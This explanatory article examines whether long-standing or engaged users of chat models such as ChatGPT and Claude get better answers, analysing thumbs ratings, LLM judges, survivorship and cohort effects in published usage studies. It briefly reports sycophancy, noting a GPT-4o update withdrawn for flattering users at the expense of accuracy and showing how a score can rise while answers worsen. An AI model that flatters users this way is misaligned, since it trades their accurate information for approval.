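# User engagement and answer quality in deployed chat models

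## What engagement, satisfaction and accuracy mean here

A chat model is a large language model that a company offers to the public as a conversational product. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some people type a single line now and then, while others come back daily, paste in documents, and argue with the answers. Many people believe that the second group gets better answers because of how they use the model.

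Some data support the belief. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Index* report on Claude usage, found a higher success rate among people who had signed up at least six months earlier. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, a news article on that report in The Decoder, presented the finding as a general rule that getting good results is "a skill that improves with practice".

Whether the rule is true matters to users, developers and researchers. Users who believe it will put effort into longer prompts and follow-up questions, and may also trust an answer more because they worked for it. If practice produces better answers, people who started early will get further ahead, and teaching newcomers would help them catch up. Teaching would help much less if the early users were different from the start. Developers use approval data to choose which model to release and, in part,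 to train the next one, so they need to know whether happier users got more accurate answers. Researchers who read chat logs to learn why a model answers as it does can easily mistake a fact about the users for a fact about the model.

### The terms

*Engagement* means how much a person uses a chat model and in what ways. It covers tenure (the time since the user signed up), frequency of use, the number of turns in a conversation, how detailed the prompts are, and whether the user follows up on or challenges an answer. Someone with a three-year-old account may send only one-line questions, so a result about tenure is not necessarily a result about prompting.

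*Satisfaction* is the user's approval of an answer. Users can state it by rating the answer, for example with a thumbs up (explicit feedback), or researchers can infer it from what the user does next, such as thanking the model or repeating the question (implicit feedback). The International Organization for Standardization's usability standard, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines satisfaction as the extent to which a person's responses to using a product meet that person's needs and expectations. Expectations matter because a user who has learned over a year what a model does badly will expect less of it, and may be happier with the same answer.

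*Accuracy* is whether an answer is correct according to a check that does not depend on the user's opinion, such as a reference answer or a test that runs the code. Asking users whether an answer was correct measures perceived accuracy instead. In the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5 and separately marked hallucinations, which are false or invented statements. Separating the two judgments is useful, but both still come from the same person.

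*Task success* is whether the user achieved their goal. ISO defines a related term, effectiveness, as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals, and it defines a goal as an intended outcome. An accurate answer to the wrong question leaves the task undone, and a small error in a long answer may not prevent success. Studies use such different methods to judge whether users achieved their goals that a success rate means little unless the reader knows the method.

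A user can be satisfied with an inaccurate answer or dissatisfied with an accurate one. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and gets the reply "State College". The capital was Harrisburg, but the user may well prefer this short, definite reply to an admission that the model is not sure. In their experiment, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Conversely, a novelist who has set half a book in Philadelphia, believing it was still the state capital in 1850, would be unhappy to ask the model for confirmation and be told, correctly, that it was Harrisburg.

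Task success and satisfaction can also differ. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, includes a tutoring answer with a correct program and a correct worked result, but a wrong explanation of the one step the user wanted to understand. Someone grading only the program would count the answer as a success. The benchmark also includes the reverse case, a consultation in which two exchanges earned full credit for meeting the user's needs but scored about 27 and 69 for covering the task.

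### How engagement can reach an answer

A user cannot make a model cleverer, in the ordinary sense, by talking to it. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life cycle as training the model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. The weights stay the same while people chat with the model. Developers change them separately, by training and releasing a new version.

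So the influence must come by another route, and the most direct is the text itself. A model writes each reply from its context, which is everything it is given at that moment: the company's standing instructions, any uploaded files, the conversation so far and the newest message. A detailed prompt adds information to the context, and a follow-up such as "the second figure doesn't match the table" adds a correction. The length of time someone has been a user has no effect by this route. If a customer of three years and a first-day visitor send the same words to the same model, with the same settings and nothing stored about either of them, their answers will differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If long-standing users get better answers, something they write, store, select or ask about must be different.

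Stored memory is one candidate. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources ChatGPT can use to personalise a reply, depending on plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library, and connected apps such as Gmail. The software retrieves what seems relevant and adds it to the context without changing the model's weights. According to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), production assistants overwhelmingly work this way. Memory alone can improve results. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights succeeded more often from trial to trial as an external store filled with rules drawn from their earlier attempts, while the same models without the store did not improve. Those rules came from feedback on whether the task had worked. A store of facts about the user's job and tastes might improve accuracy less and do more to make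 answers feel agreeable.

The choice of model, plan and settings also matters, though it is separate from conversational skill. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its family. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Sol at higher levels of "thinking" (the amount of computation the model spends before it answers), and the Pro plan adds GPT-6 Pro. People who use a product a lot are presumably more likely to pay for it, and so to have access to these models. But a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 at medium thinking until the allowance resets. The choice of model is also related to the task. Anthropic found that, among paying users of Claude, the strongest class of models has a larger share of the conversations about better-paid work.

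The rules on this route also change over time. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it included a router, a component that decided which of several models would take a request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router responded to explicit phrases such as "think hard about this", among other things. Users who had learned to type such a phrase could get a different model. OpenAI now states that on the Plus and Pro plans, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" will not switch the thinking level. The words still enter the context and may have some effect there, but the main way the trick worked in 2025 is gone. Estimates of how much experience helps would therefore differ between logs from the two periods.

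Engagement can affect answer quality slowly, through training. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the relevant setting is on, but it excludes business and education workspaces by default. It also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). A user who approves of an answer today may therefore shape a later model. But everyone gets that model, including people who never rate anything, so training is a poor explanation for why one user gets better answers than another on the same day.

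The time between a chat and training on it can be short. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model on how users respond to it, and Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports an interval of five hours between new versions. But it is still right to assume that general chat products have frozen weights.

### Splitting a gap between users

Suppose a log shows that engaged users have better outcomes than the rest. Let $Y$ be the outcome of a conversation, say 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let $E$ be 1 for an engaged user and 0 for any other, and let $E[\ldots]$ with brackets stand for an average. Now write $Y(1)$ for the outcome a conversation would have if the user behaved in the engaged way, and $Y(0)$ for the outcome if the same user, with the same task, did not. Then

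$$E[Y|E=1] - E[Y|E=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0)|E=1] + \big(E[Y(0)|E=1] - E[Y(0)|E=0]\big)$$

The observed gap equals the effect of engagement on engaged users plus the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. This follows from subtracting the average of $Y(0)$ among engaged users from the gap and adding it back, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to chat models.

The gap in success rates between engaged users and others doesn't by itself show how much engagement helped. In an invented example, engaged users succeed in 70% of conversations and others in 62%, a gap of eight percentage points. If the engaged users would have reached 68% without their habits, engagement added two points and the other six would have existed anyway. If they bring harder problems and would have reached only 57%, engagement added thirteen points, more than the raw gap. The same log fits both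 cases because it doesn't record how often engaged users would have succeeded without their habits.

For some kinds of engagement, $Y(0)$ is hard to define. A researcher can shorten a detailed prompt and send it again, but can't change a user's tenure in the same way. The comparison would be with the same person, bringing the same problem on the same day, who had signed up only the day before.

Several familiar errors can arise in the second term. *Selection bias* is error that arises because the people or conversations measured differ from those they are compared with or taken to represent. For example, if the people who found the product useless have left, the remaining long-standing users will look good whether or not they learned anything (survivorship bias). A *confounder* is something that affects both engagement and the outcome, and so creates or hides a link between them. Task difficulty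 is an obvious candidate, because Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude's success rate falls as the time a human would need for the task rises. *Reverse causation* means that the answer changes the user's engagement, and not the other way round. The direction of this error is hard to guess for conversation length, because a good first answer can keep someone talking, but so can a bad one that needs several corrections.

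### What a recorded score contains

The first formula takes $Y$ for granted. In practice $Y$ is a number that someone or something assigned, and it may reward more than correctness. A simple way to write this is

$$S = a \cdot A + b \cdot P + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the recorded score, $A$ is accuracy, $P$ is pleasingness (whatever makes an answer welcome apart from its being correct), $a$ and $b$ are the weights the score gives to each, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, an answer that loses 0.05 in accuracy and gains 0.20 in pleasingness scores 0.05 higher, leaving noise aside. The score went up and the answer got worse.

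The straight-line form is a simplification, but the weights correspond to something real. The weight $b$ is close to zero for a test against reference answers and probably large for a thumbs up, though nobody chose that value. Developers do choose the weights in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of weighted reward signals in which the correctness of answers is separate from whether users like them.

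The score often comes from an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads conversations or answers and grades them. LLM judges can grade different things. In Anthropic's report, Claude estimated task success by assessing whether each conversation had been successful. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model gave replies in logged programming chats a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, which is an estimate of approval. Neither grade establishes whether the answer was correct.

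Putting $S$ in the place of $Y$ joins the two formulas. If the noise is the same on average for both groups, the gap in scores has four parts:

- the effect of engagement on accuracy, times $a$
- the effect of engagement on pleasingness, times $b$
- the difference in accuracy that existed anyway, times $a$
- the difference in pleasingness that existed anyway, times $b$

The everyday claim that using the model more or better gets a person more correct answers is about only the first part, but a usage log records the sum of the parts.

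## How a chat log is turned into a quality score

A chat log records the messages, their times, an account identifier and occasionally a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. It has no quality score, so anyone comparing engaged users with the rest must first choose something to serve as one. The main choices are the thumbs ratings, the user's next message, a language model's rating of the whole transcript, and whether the user comes back.

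### Thumbs ratings

When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, the log records a positive or negative mark, and an analyst can report the share of marks that are positive. This explicit feedback shows whether the user approved of the answer, but not why. A user may click thumbs up because the answer was correct, because it was short, or because it took the user's side.

Rating is also voluntary, which can badly distort the overall rating. Suppose half of 10,000 chats please the user, and 4% of pleased users click thumbs up while 1% of displeased users click thumbs down. The log then contains 200 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, so 80% of the ratings are positive although only 50% of the chats pleased the user. Collecting more data doesn't correct this, because a million chats at the same click rates would still give 80%, with a smaller margin of error.

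If pleased users only ever click thumbs up and displeased users only thumbs down, then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} = \frac{\text{pleased}}{\text{displeased}} \times \frac{r_p}{r_d}$$

where $r_p$ is the share of pleased users who rate and $r_d$ is the share of displeased users who do. The log supplies the left-hand side and neither of the ratios on the right. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, found that 86% of ratings were thumbs up in a sample of roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT answers. If pleased and displeased users were equally likely to rate, then 86% of the answers pleased the user. If pleased users were four times as likely to rate, as in the invented example, the figure drops to about 61%. If displeased users were twice as likely to rate, it rises to about 92%.

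Two groups can still be compared despite this problem if they have the same rating habits, but long-standing users may rate differently from newcomers. Suppose they are pleased as often as newcomers but report bad answers less, so that only 0.5% of the displeased ones rate. Their 10,000 chats yield 200 thumbs up and 25 thumbs down, or 89% positive, against 80% for the newcomers. The nine-point lead comes entirely from the difference in rating habits.

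### The user's next message

A user who never clicks thumbs up or down may still show what they thought of an answer in their next message. Chatterji and colleagues used this to build a measure called Interaction Quality. They sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one user message at random from each. They gave GPT-5 that message, up to ten messages before it and the two after it, which would normally be ChatGPT's reply and the user's response to that reply. They had GPT-5 check the response for satisfaction or dissatisfaction and assign a label of Good, Bad or Unknown.

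"Thanks, that works" would presumably count as Good, and "no, I asked for the 2024 figures" as Bad. "Now do the same for Germany" is harder to classify. The exact rule isn't public because the researchers withheld the prompt for this classifier, though they published the prompts for their others.

Among interactions with a clear label, the share labeled Good rose from about 75% in late 2024 to a little over 80% by July 2025.

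Better models are an obvious explanation for the rise, but people also asked for different things. Technical Help, which has a low ratio of 2.7 Good labels per Bad label, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Self-Expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, has a ratio above seven, and the researchers link that high rating to the topic's growth. But Multimedia, which has the lowest ratio at 1.7, also grew, from 2% of messages to just over 7%. The users changed too, as total daily messages grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. The study gives each topic's ratio only as an average for the whole period, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from better answers, easier requests or different users.

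The labels also differ by what the user wanted. The study sorts messages into Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting output such as an email or a program) and Expressing (neither). Asking messages were substantially more likely to get a Good label than the other two kinds, and direct user feedback on them was also more positive. Asking and Doing had equal shares of messages in July 2024, but by late June 2025 Asking made up 51.6% and Doing 34.6%.

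Chatterji and colleagues describe this as higher quality, but it could also be that users notice faults more easily in Doing answers. One of the study's examples of Doing is a request for a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for setting up a software environment. If the file doesn't work, the user finds out within minutes. One of its examples of Asking is a question about last year's inflation rate. If the model's answer is off by half a point, the user will probably say thanks and move on. The Good label reflects the user's thanks whether or not the answer was right, so it doesn't measure how often satisfied users were given a wrong answer.

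#### How the labels compare with thumbs

The researchers checked the labels against thumbs ratings, using the 60,000 rated answers mentioned above, each followed by another user message for GPT-5 to score. A Good label was 9.5 times as likely as a Bad one after a thumbs up, but the two were about equally likely after a thumbs down.

These figures allow a rough reconstruction. Take 1,000 rated answers whose next message got a clear label, and assume that clear labels are equally common after both kinds of thumb:

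| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 778 | 82 | 860 |
| Thumbs down | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

When GPT-5 labels an answer Bad, the chance that the user gave it a thumbs down rises from 14% to 46%. But users had approved more than half of the answers labeled Bad. Labels and votes can disagree without GPT-5 making an error, because someone can like an answer and still ask for a correction, or dislike an answer and carry on politely.

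Unknown may not be a neutral label either. Chatterji and colleagues report that Unknown labels split roughly evenly between thumbs up and thumbs down. If this means equal numbers, thumbs down are heavily over-represented among the Unknowns, since they make up only 14% of all ratings. The ratio of Good to Bad would then leave out a disproportionate number of them, and the table would overstate how well the classifier performs.

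#### How well people agree on the labels

Three OpenAI annotators labelled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats with a third-party chatbot. To measure their agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For Interaction Quality, the average kappa was 0.20 between two humans and 0.14 between GPT-5 and the label that most humans chose (95% confidence interval for the latter: 0.01 to 0.27). If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.20 means two people agree 60% of the time.

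The same annotators agreed with each other much more on other questions. The average kappa between humans was 0.66 on whether a message was related to work and 0.60 on whether it was Asking, Doing or Expressing. It is apparently much easier to tell from a log what a user wants than whether they liked the answer.

The annotators were at a disadvantage because they saw only a one-sentence summary of the earlier conversation and the user's next message, not the reply the user was responding to. The researchers left out the reply because replies are often very long and may need an expert to evaluate. They kept the classifier despite its low scores, arguing that the low agreement mainly shows how difficult it is to infer satisfaction from text. That is probably true, but the labels are still noisy. The direction of the errors also varied. GPT-5 used Bad somewhat less often than humans in the main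 check, but more often than humans in a smaller set of 46 messages used for development.

Noise of this kind matters less for an average over a million messages than for a single message. Random mistakes mostly make two groups look more alike than they are. Mistakes that depend on how people write are worse, because they can create a difference where there is none. An experienced user who routinely types "no, shorter" may get Bad labels, while a polite beginner who thanks the model for the same answer gets Good ones. Politeness may also explain part of the high score for Self-Expression, since people tend to write friendly messages when they are having a friendly chat.

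#### Chats that stop after one answer

The method has no evidence to use when the user doesn't write again. Someone who got a perfect answer and left produces the same log as someone who gave up. Such cases can be the majority. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* split logs from WildChat and another public collection by topic, and 46,864 of the resulting 66,371 programming conversations (71%) had only one turn. The last answer in a longer conversation has the same problem, and it is often the one that matters most.

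### A language model's verdict on the transcript

An LLM judge of task success can grade a conversation whether or not the user responds, because the grade is the model's own assessment of whether the task was completed. The Interaction Quality classifier is also a language model, but it looks for the user's reaction.

Anthropic's measure of task success is a verdict of this kind, with Claude as the judge. For its January 2026 report, the company took a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer product, and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. All came from one week in November 2025. Claude then answered a set of questions about each anonymised transcript, including whether the task had succeeded. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 67% overall, 61% for a large group of software development requests and 78% for help with managing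 everyday life.

The judge has only the transcript. It can check whether the reply covers everything the user asked for, and it can detect an obvious mistake or a complaint, but it can't check what happened afterwards. If a user writes "great, I'll run it tonight" and the program later crashes, the transcript includes the user's approval but not the crash. A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it grades, so one Claude model may accept a false statement written by another with similar training.

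To check the measure, Anthropic compared Claude's answers to several versions of the question with a human researcher's ratings. It used a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback, because it had permission to read those. Claude's answers matched the researcher's ratings better when the question about success was simple than when it was detailed. Anthropic calls its final measures "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of them as exact, but it doesn't say how often Claude and the researcher agreed about success.

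Directional accuracy is probably enough to show that software tasks fail more often than everyday ones, because the gap is 17 points. Detecting a gap of a few points between two groups of users requires a more precise measure. The validation also has two of the problems described earlier. The transcripts came from users who had chosen to give feedback, and the human researcher read the same text as the judge, so neither knew whether the program ran. Anthropic has outside evidence for some of its other measures, such as a correlation between Claude's time estimates and the time that real software tasks took, but it reports no such check for its measure of success.

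The score also depends on how much of the conversation the judge receives. API records contain one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and their success rate is 49%, lower than Claude.ai's. Some of the difference may be real, and the tasks also differ, but a good intermediate step can look like an unfinished job when the rest of the session is missing. Anthropic also changed the judge from Sonnet 4 in its previous report to Sonnet 4.5 in this one, and notes that different models can classify the same material differently, though usually by a modest amount.

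#### Can a judge predict what users think?

Two studies seem to disagree about this. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked the users themselves. They built a "deep research" tool, which searches scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. The tool first infers a profile of the user from papers the user selects, then proposes ways to tailor the report. It did very well in standard automated tests with simulated users and LLM judges.

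The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists who already used such tools. Each spent 90 minutes with the system and brought five papers and three questions of their own. They made 1,044 judgments about the profiles, proposed actions and reports, and were satisfied 73% of the time. The researchers sorted the complaints into types. Some profiles overstated what a user knew, some proposed actions would have narrowed the report too much, and some reports were too vague to be useful. The earlier automated tests had caught none of the nine most common types of complaint.

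In the final step, the researchers tested whether four LLM judges could predict which outputs users had disliked. For each disliked output, they added two that the same user had liked, one picked at random and one chosen for its similar style. Always guessing "liked" would therefore be right about two thirds of the time. The judges received the same background material as the users, along with definitions of each type of complaint and six worked examples. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked".

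*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* reports a more favourable result. The researchers reviewed 378 programming conversations by hand to check the satisfaction scores the DeepSeek model had given on a five-point scale, and their results matched the model's in over 87% of cases.

The results can differ mainly because the studies compared the judge with different people. The deep-research study compared its verdicts with what the user had said, while the coding study compared them with what the researchers concluded from the log. The researchers considered the quality of the reply and looked for cues in the user's next message, such as thanks, a complaint about an error, or words like "don't" and "no". A language model can pick up the same cues, which may explain why it often reached the same conclusion. The researchers and the model could both be wrong about a user who was annoyed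 but didn't say so.

Some of users' opinions never appear in the text. Balepur and colleagues found that some users rejected a proposed action because they doubted the tool could carry it out, and others disliked statements in their profile that were accurate but unimportant to them. Dissatisfaction is easier to detect when a programmer's code has failed, because the programmer is more likely to paste in the error message.

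The numbers are also on different scales. The 87% is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. If a reviewer and a model each called 90% of replies satisfactory at random, they would agree 82% of the time, and 87% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.28. The real kappa was probably higher, because average scores for different kinds of coding task ranged from 2.69 to 3.99, which suggests that grades were more spread out. The deep-research test, by contrast, was deliberately hard because it paired each disliked output with a similar one that the user had liked.

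The negative result comes from one tool and 21 users, all in computer science, and Balepur and colleagues accept that a better prompt or a model trained on more data might succeed. It is still more relevant than the coding study to whether an LLM's satisfaction score can be read as the user's own opinion. The coding study supports a weaker claim, that a model's reading of a programming log is often close to a careful outsider's.

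### Return visits

All these scores measure only what happens within a conversation. Account records show whether the user came back afterward. The usual measure is a retention rate, the share of people from a given sign-up period who are still active some months later. It includes people who never rate an answer or say thanks, and it needs no judge.

Chatterji and colleagues report a similar measure, daily messages per weekly active user, for groups of people who signed up at different times. Earlier groups consistently sent more messages, and the number also grew within every group. The researchers attribute the growth to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for them.

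Users may return to a chat model because its answers are good, out of habit, or because their employer has paid for the subscription. A high message count can also be a sign of poor quality, since a user may write more because the answer was bad.

Dividing total messages by the number of active users can also make the average rise when nobody is sending more messages. Suppose a sign-up group has five people who send two messages a day and five who send ten, for an average of six. If the five light users leave, the average rises to ten.

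Users may also leave without being unhappy. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the Technical Help category may have shrunk on ChatGPT because programming was moving to the API and to autonomous coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex. If a programmer liked ChatGPT's code so much that she moved all her work to Codex, she would look like someone who had lost interest in the ChatGPT records.

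## Why long-standing users appear to get better answers

The best-known evidence that people get better at using chat models comes from Anthropic's analysis of a million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Anthropic compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier (high-tenure) with everyone else (low-tenure). Claude itself rated the transcripts, and it rated high-tenure users' conversations as successful more often.

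Long-standing users also used Claude differently from newer users. According to figures from the report cited by PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, they were 8.7 percentage points less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction and 3.6 points more likely to build on an answer over several turns. They were also about 7 points more likely to be using Claude for work. Their prompts took an estimated 12.3 years of schooling to understand, compared with 11.5 for newer users. The tasks whose users had the longest average tenure included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the shortest included writing haikus and checking sports scores.

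### How large the gap is

The "10% higher success rate" for long-standing users in the report's summary is a relative increase, not ten percentage points. According to PPC Land, the success rates were 66.7% for low-tenure users and 73.1% for high-tenure users. The difference of 6.4 percentage points is 9.6% of the low-tenure rate, which rounds to 10%.

The same summary's figure of 10% fewer personal conversations among long-standing users is also a relative difference. In the copy of the table in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), the personal share is 44.3% for newer users and 40.3% for long-standing ones, a difference of four percentage points, or about 9% in relative terms.

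Anthropic then estimated the gap with three regressions, each holding more factors constant than the last. The table shows these estimates alongside the headline figure, using 66.7% as the base throughout.

| Comparison | Gap in percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rates | 6.4 | 9.6% |
| Regression without controls | about 5 | about 7.5% |
| Within the same task | about 3 | about 4.5% |
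| With all controls | about 4 | about 6% |

The averages differ by 6.4 points, but the regression without controls gives a difference of about 5, and the report's main text doesn't explain why. The two figures may come from slightly different sets of conversations, because the regressions use individual conversation records that meet the company's privacy thresholds.

The 10% figure is therefore the gap before any controls. With controls, the gap is 3 or 4 points, or roughly 5 to 6%. Because the summary goes on to state that the association "is not explained by their task selection, country of origin, or other factors", a reader would reasonably conclude that the gap was still 10% after the controls.

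### What the controls remove

The within-task figure comes from *fixed effects*. Each conversation gets a task label from O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up different occupations, and belongs to a cluster of similar requests. The regression allows each label and cluster its own baseline success rate. With a single set of task labels, the equation would be

$$Y_i = \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta H_i + \varepsilon_i$$

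where $Y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\alpha_{t(i)}$ is the baseline for its task, $H_i$ is 1 for a high-tenure user, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. The coefficient $\beta$ is an average of the gaps between long-standing and newer users inside each task.

Suppose people use Claude for only two tasks, polishing letters and repairing spreadsheets. Newer users succeed with 80% of letters and 60% of spreadsheets, and long-standing users with 83% and 63%. If newer users bring equal numbers of each, their overall success rate is 70%. If 60% of long-standing users' requests are letters, their overall rate is 75%. The overall gap is five points, but the gap on each task is only three. The other two points arise because letters, the easier task, make up a larger share of long-standing users' requests.

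The average gives little weight to tasks whose conversations come almost entirely from one group. In the equation above, a task's weight is proportional to $n_t h_t (1-h_t)$, where $n_t$ is its number of conversations and $h_t$ is the share from long-standing users. A task with 1,000 conversations split evenly between the groups gets a weight of 250, while one with 950 of its 1,000 conversations from long-standing users gets 47.5. If almost all AI research conversations come from long-standing users, that task will hardly affect the estimate.

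Comparing like with like reduced long-standing users' advantage from 5 points to 3, which suggests that on balance they brought tasks at which Claude does well. This is a little surprising because their work requires more education, and Anthropic had found in January that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a human longer. If harder tasks had been lowering their success rate, the comparison should have widened the gap. Long-standing users may have learned what to ask for. The March report raises another possibility, that people whose work suited Claude kept using it.

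Adding controls for the model, the type of use (work, personal or coursework) and the country raised the estimate back to 4 points. The text also lists language as a control, but the figure's caption doesn't. The rise means that some of these factors had been lowering long-standing users' success rate. Their greater use of Claude for work is likely one of them, since software requests succeed less often than everyday ones.

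Controls can also remove some of the benefit of experience. A lawyer may learn that Opus, Claude's most capable class of models, handles her contracts better than the default, but a regression that compares users of the same model leaves out the benefit of that choice. Controlling for task likewise leaves out the benefit of learning which tasks not to give Claude. If these choices count as skill, 3 or 4 points may underestimate the value of experience.

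The estimate could just as well be too high, because each request cluster is broad. One of the report's examples, "Perform corporate financial analysis, valuation, and modeling for specific companies", could cover both a student valuing Apple for practice and an analyst valuing a private firm with incomplete accounts. The controls also leave out the user's profession, education and skill at explaining a problem.

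### People who were better from the start

A programmer who signed up in 2024 may have written precise requests from her first day. She would then raise the average for long-standing users even if she had learned nothing from using Claude. Researchers call this a *cohort effect*, a difference between people who joined at different times that already existed when they joined.

Anthropic accepts that the result could arise because high-tenure users are "self-selected" and early adopters may be more technical. Its country data are consistent with this. Claude use is sometimes more complex in poorer countries, where few people use it, than in richer ones, and Anthropic attributes this to early adopters still making up most of the users there.

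One week of data can't separate practice from early adoption, because

$$\text{tenure} = \text{date of the conversation} - \text{date of sign-up}$$

All the conversations took place within the same eight days, so a user with six more months of tenure always signed up about six months earlier. The regression therefore can't vary tenure while holding the sign-up date fixed, and more conversations from the same period wouldn't change this. According to a footnote in the report, the results are similar under other definitions of high tenure. This suggests that they don't depend on the choice of six months, but any cutoff would still compare earlier sign-ups with later ones.

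The newer users were also unusual that week. According to another footnote, the sampling period overlapped with the release of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Someone who tries Claude after seeing a television advertisement probably differs from someone who sought it out in 2024, even if both want help with the same task.

Anthropic responds to these worries in its report by saying that its regressions "rule out simple versions of this confounding", such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks. It is right that differences between the labelled tasks don't account for the whole gap, because about 3 points remain among conversations with the same task label. But the objection is that the users themselves differ, and the regressions control only for features of their conversations. Anthropic concedes that future work is needed to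 separate cohort effects and survivorship from learning.

Some public statements about the study were bolder. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war*, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the report's lead authors, said the analysis "shows you can develop skills" that make you better at getting value from a language model. People probably can develop such skills, but the study doesn't show this because it compared different users in a single week.

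### People who left

According to the report, its sample leaves out anyone who signed up a year earlier and has since stopped using Claude. This survivorship bias can create a gap as large as the one in the data even if no user improves.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 50 are well served and succeed in 80% of their conversations, while the other 50 are poorly served and succeed in 50%. Each user's success rate stays constant. In each of the first two six-month periods, 60% of the remaining well-served users and 20% of the remaining poorly served users stay.

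| | Well-served users (80%) | Poorly served users (50%) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new users | 50 | 50 | 65% |
| Left within six months | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| Still there after six months | 30 | 10 | 72.5% |
| Still there after a year | 18 | 2 | 77% |

Users who stay for six months average 72.5%, 7.5 points more than new users, though no individual has become better at using the model. All 100 users could be asking for help with the same kind of spreadsheet, in which case comparing users within a task would not change the gap.

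A much smaller difference in departure rates would produce a four-point gap, for example if 60% of well-served users stayed and about 35% of poorly served users did.

The last row of the table bears on another of McCrory's remarks to Axios: "The longer you've been using it, the stronger this effect." In the example, the average rises from 65% to 72.5% to 77% only because the poorly served users keep leaving, so a steady rise with tenure does not by itself show that users improve with practice. The report's main text plots the education level of prompts and the share of personal use against days since sign-up, but for success it only compares the two groups.

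Survivorship bias depends on people with worse results being more likely to leave. But people may instead leave because of the price, or because their employer chose another product. If departures were unrelated to success, the average in the example would stay at 65%. Anthropic doesn't report success rates for people who later left, so the size of the bias in its data is unknown.

Users can also move only part of their work off Claude.ai. The report describes coding as moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code, the company's programming agent, now makes up a large share of the traffic. If a long-standing user gives his hardest programming to Claude Code and keeps Claude.ai for quick questions, his success rate on Claude.ai will go up, even within the same type of coding task, because the remaining requests are easier.

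### Transcripts that look more successful

Claude judged success from the transcript alone, and experienced users may write transcripts that are easier to judge as successful. If a user says at the start what the finished answer should contain, the judge can check the answer against that description. If a user asks for two changes and then writes "good, that's the one", the transcript shows that the answer was acceptable. A newcomer who types five words, gets what she needs and closes the window provides neither kind of evidence.

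Even a modest bias in the judge can produce a gap. Suppose that long-standing and newer users both truly succeed in 60% of conversations, and that the judge passes every success but also 17% of the newer users' failures and 27% of the long-standing users' failures. The recorded success rates would then be 66.8% for newer users and 70.8% for long-standing users, a four-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

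No published test shows that Claude's judgments favour experienced users in this way. Claude might also rate experienced users lower for their blunt corrections, in which case the true gap would be larger than the recorded one.

In a post about giving outside researchers access to its usage data, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges a related weakness in its tool for analysing conversations. If a researcher words a question to Claude poorly, the resulting categories can be misleading, and the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The controls in the March study don't address this problem because none of them covers how a user writes.

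### How habits form

Learning by doing is still a plausible explanation. Someone who has used Claude for months has had many chances to notice that it answers better when told who the reader is or given the actual spreadsheet. McCrory, quoted by PPC Land, describes newcomers who treat Claude like a search bar and six months later have grasped that it works differently. The lower share of one-instruction requests among long-standing users fits that account, but it would also fit if those users had never treated Claude like a search bar.

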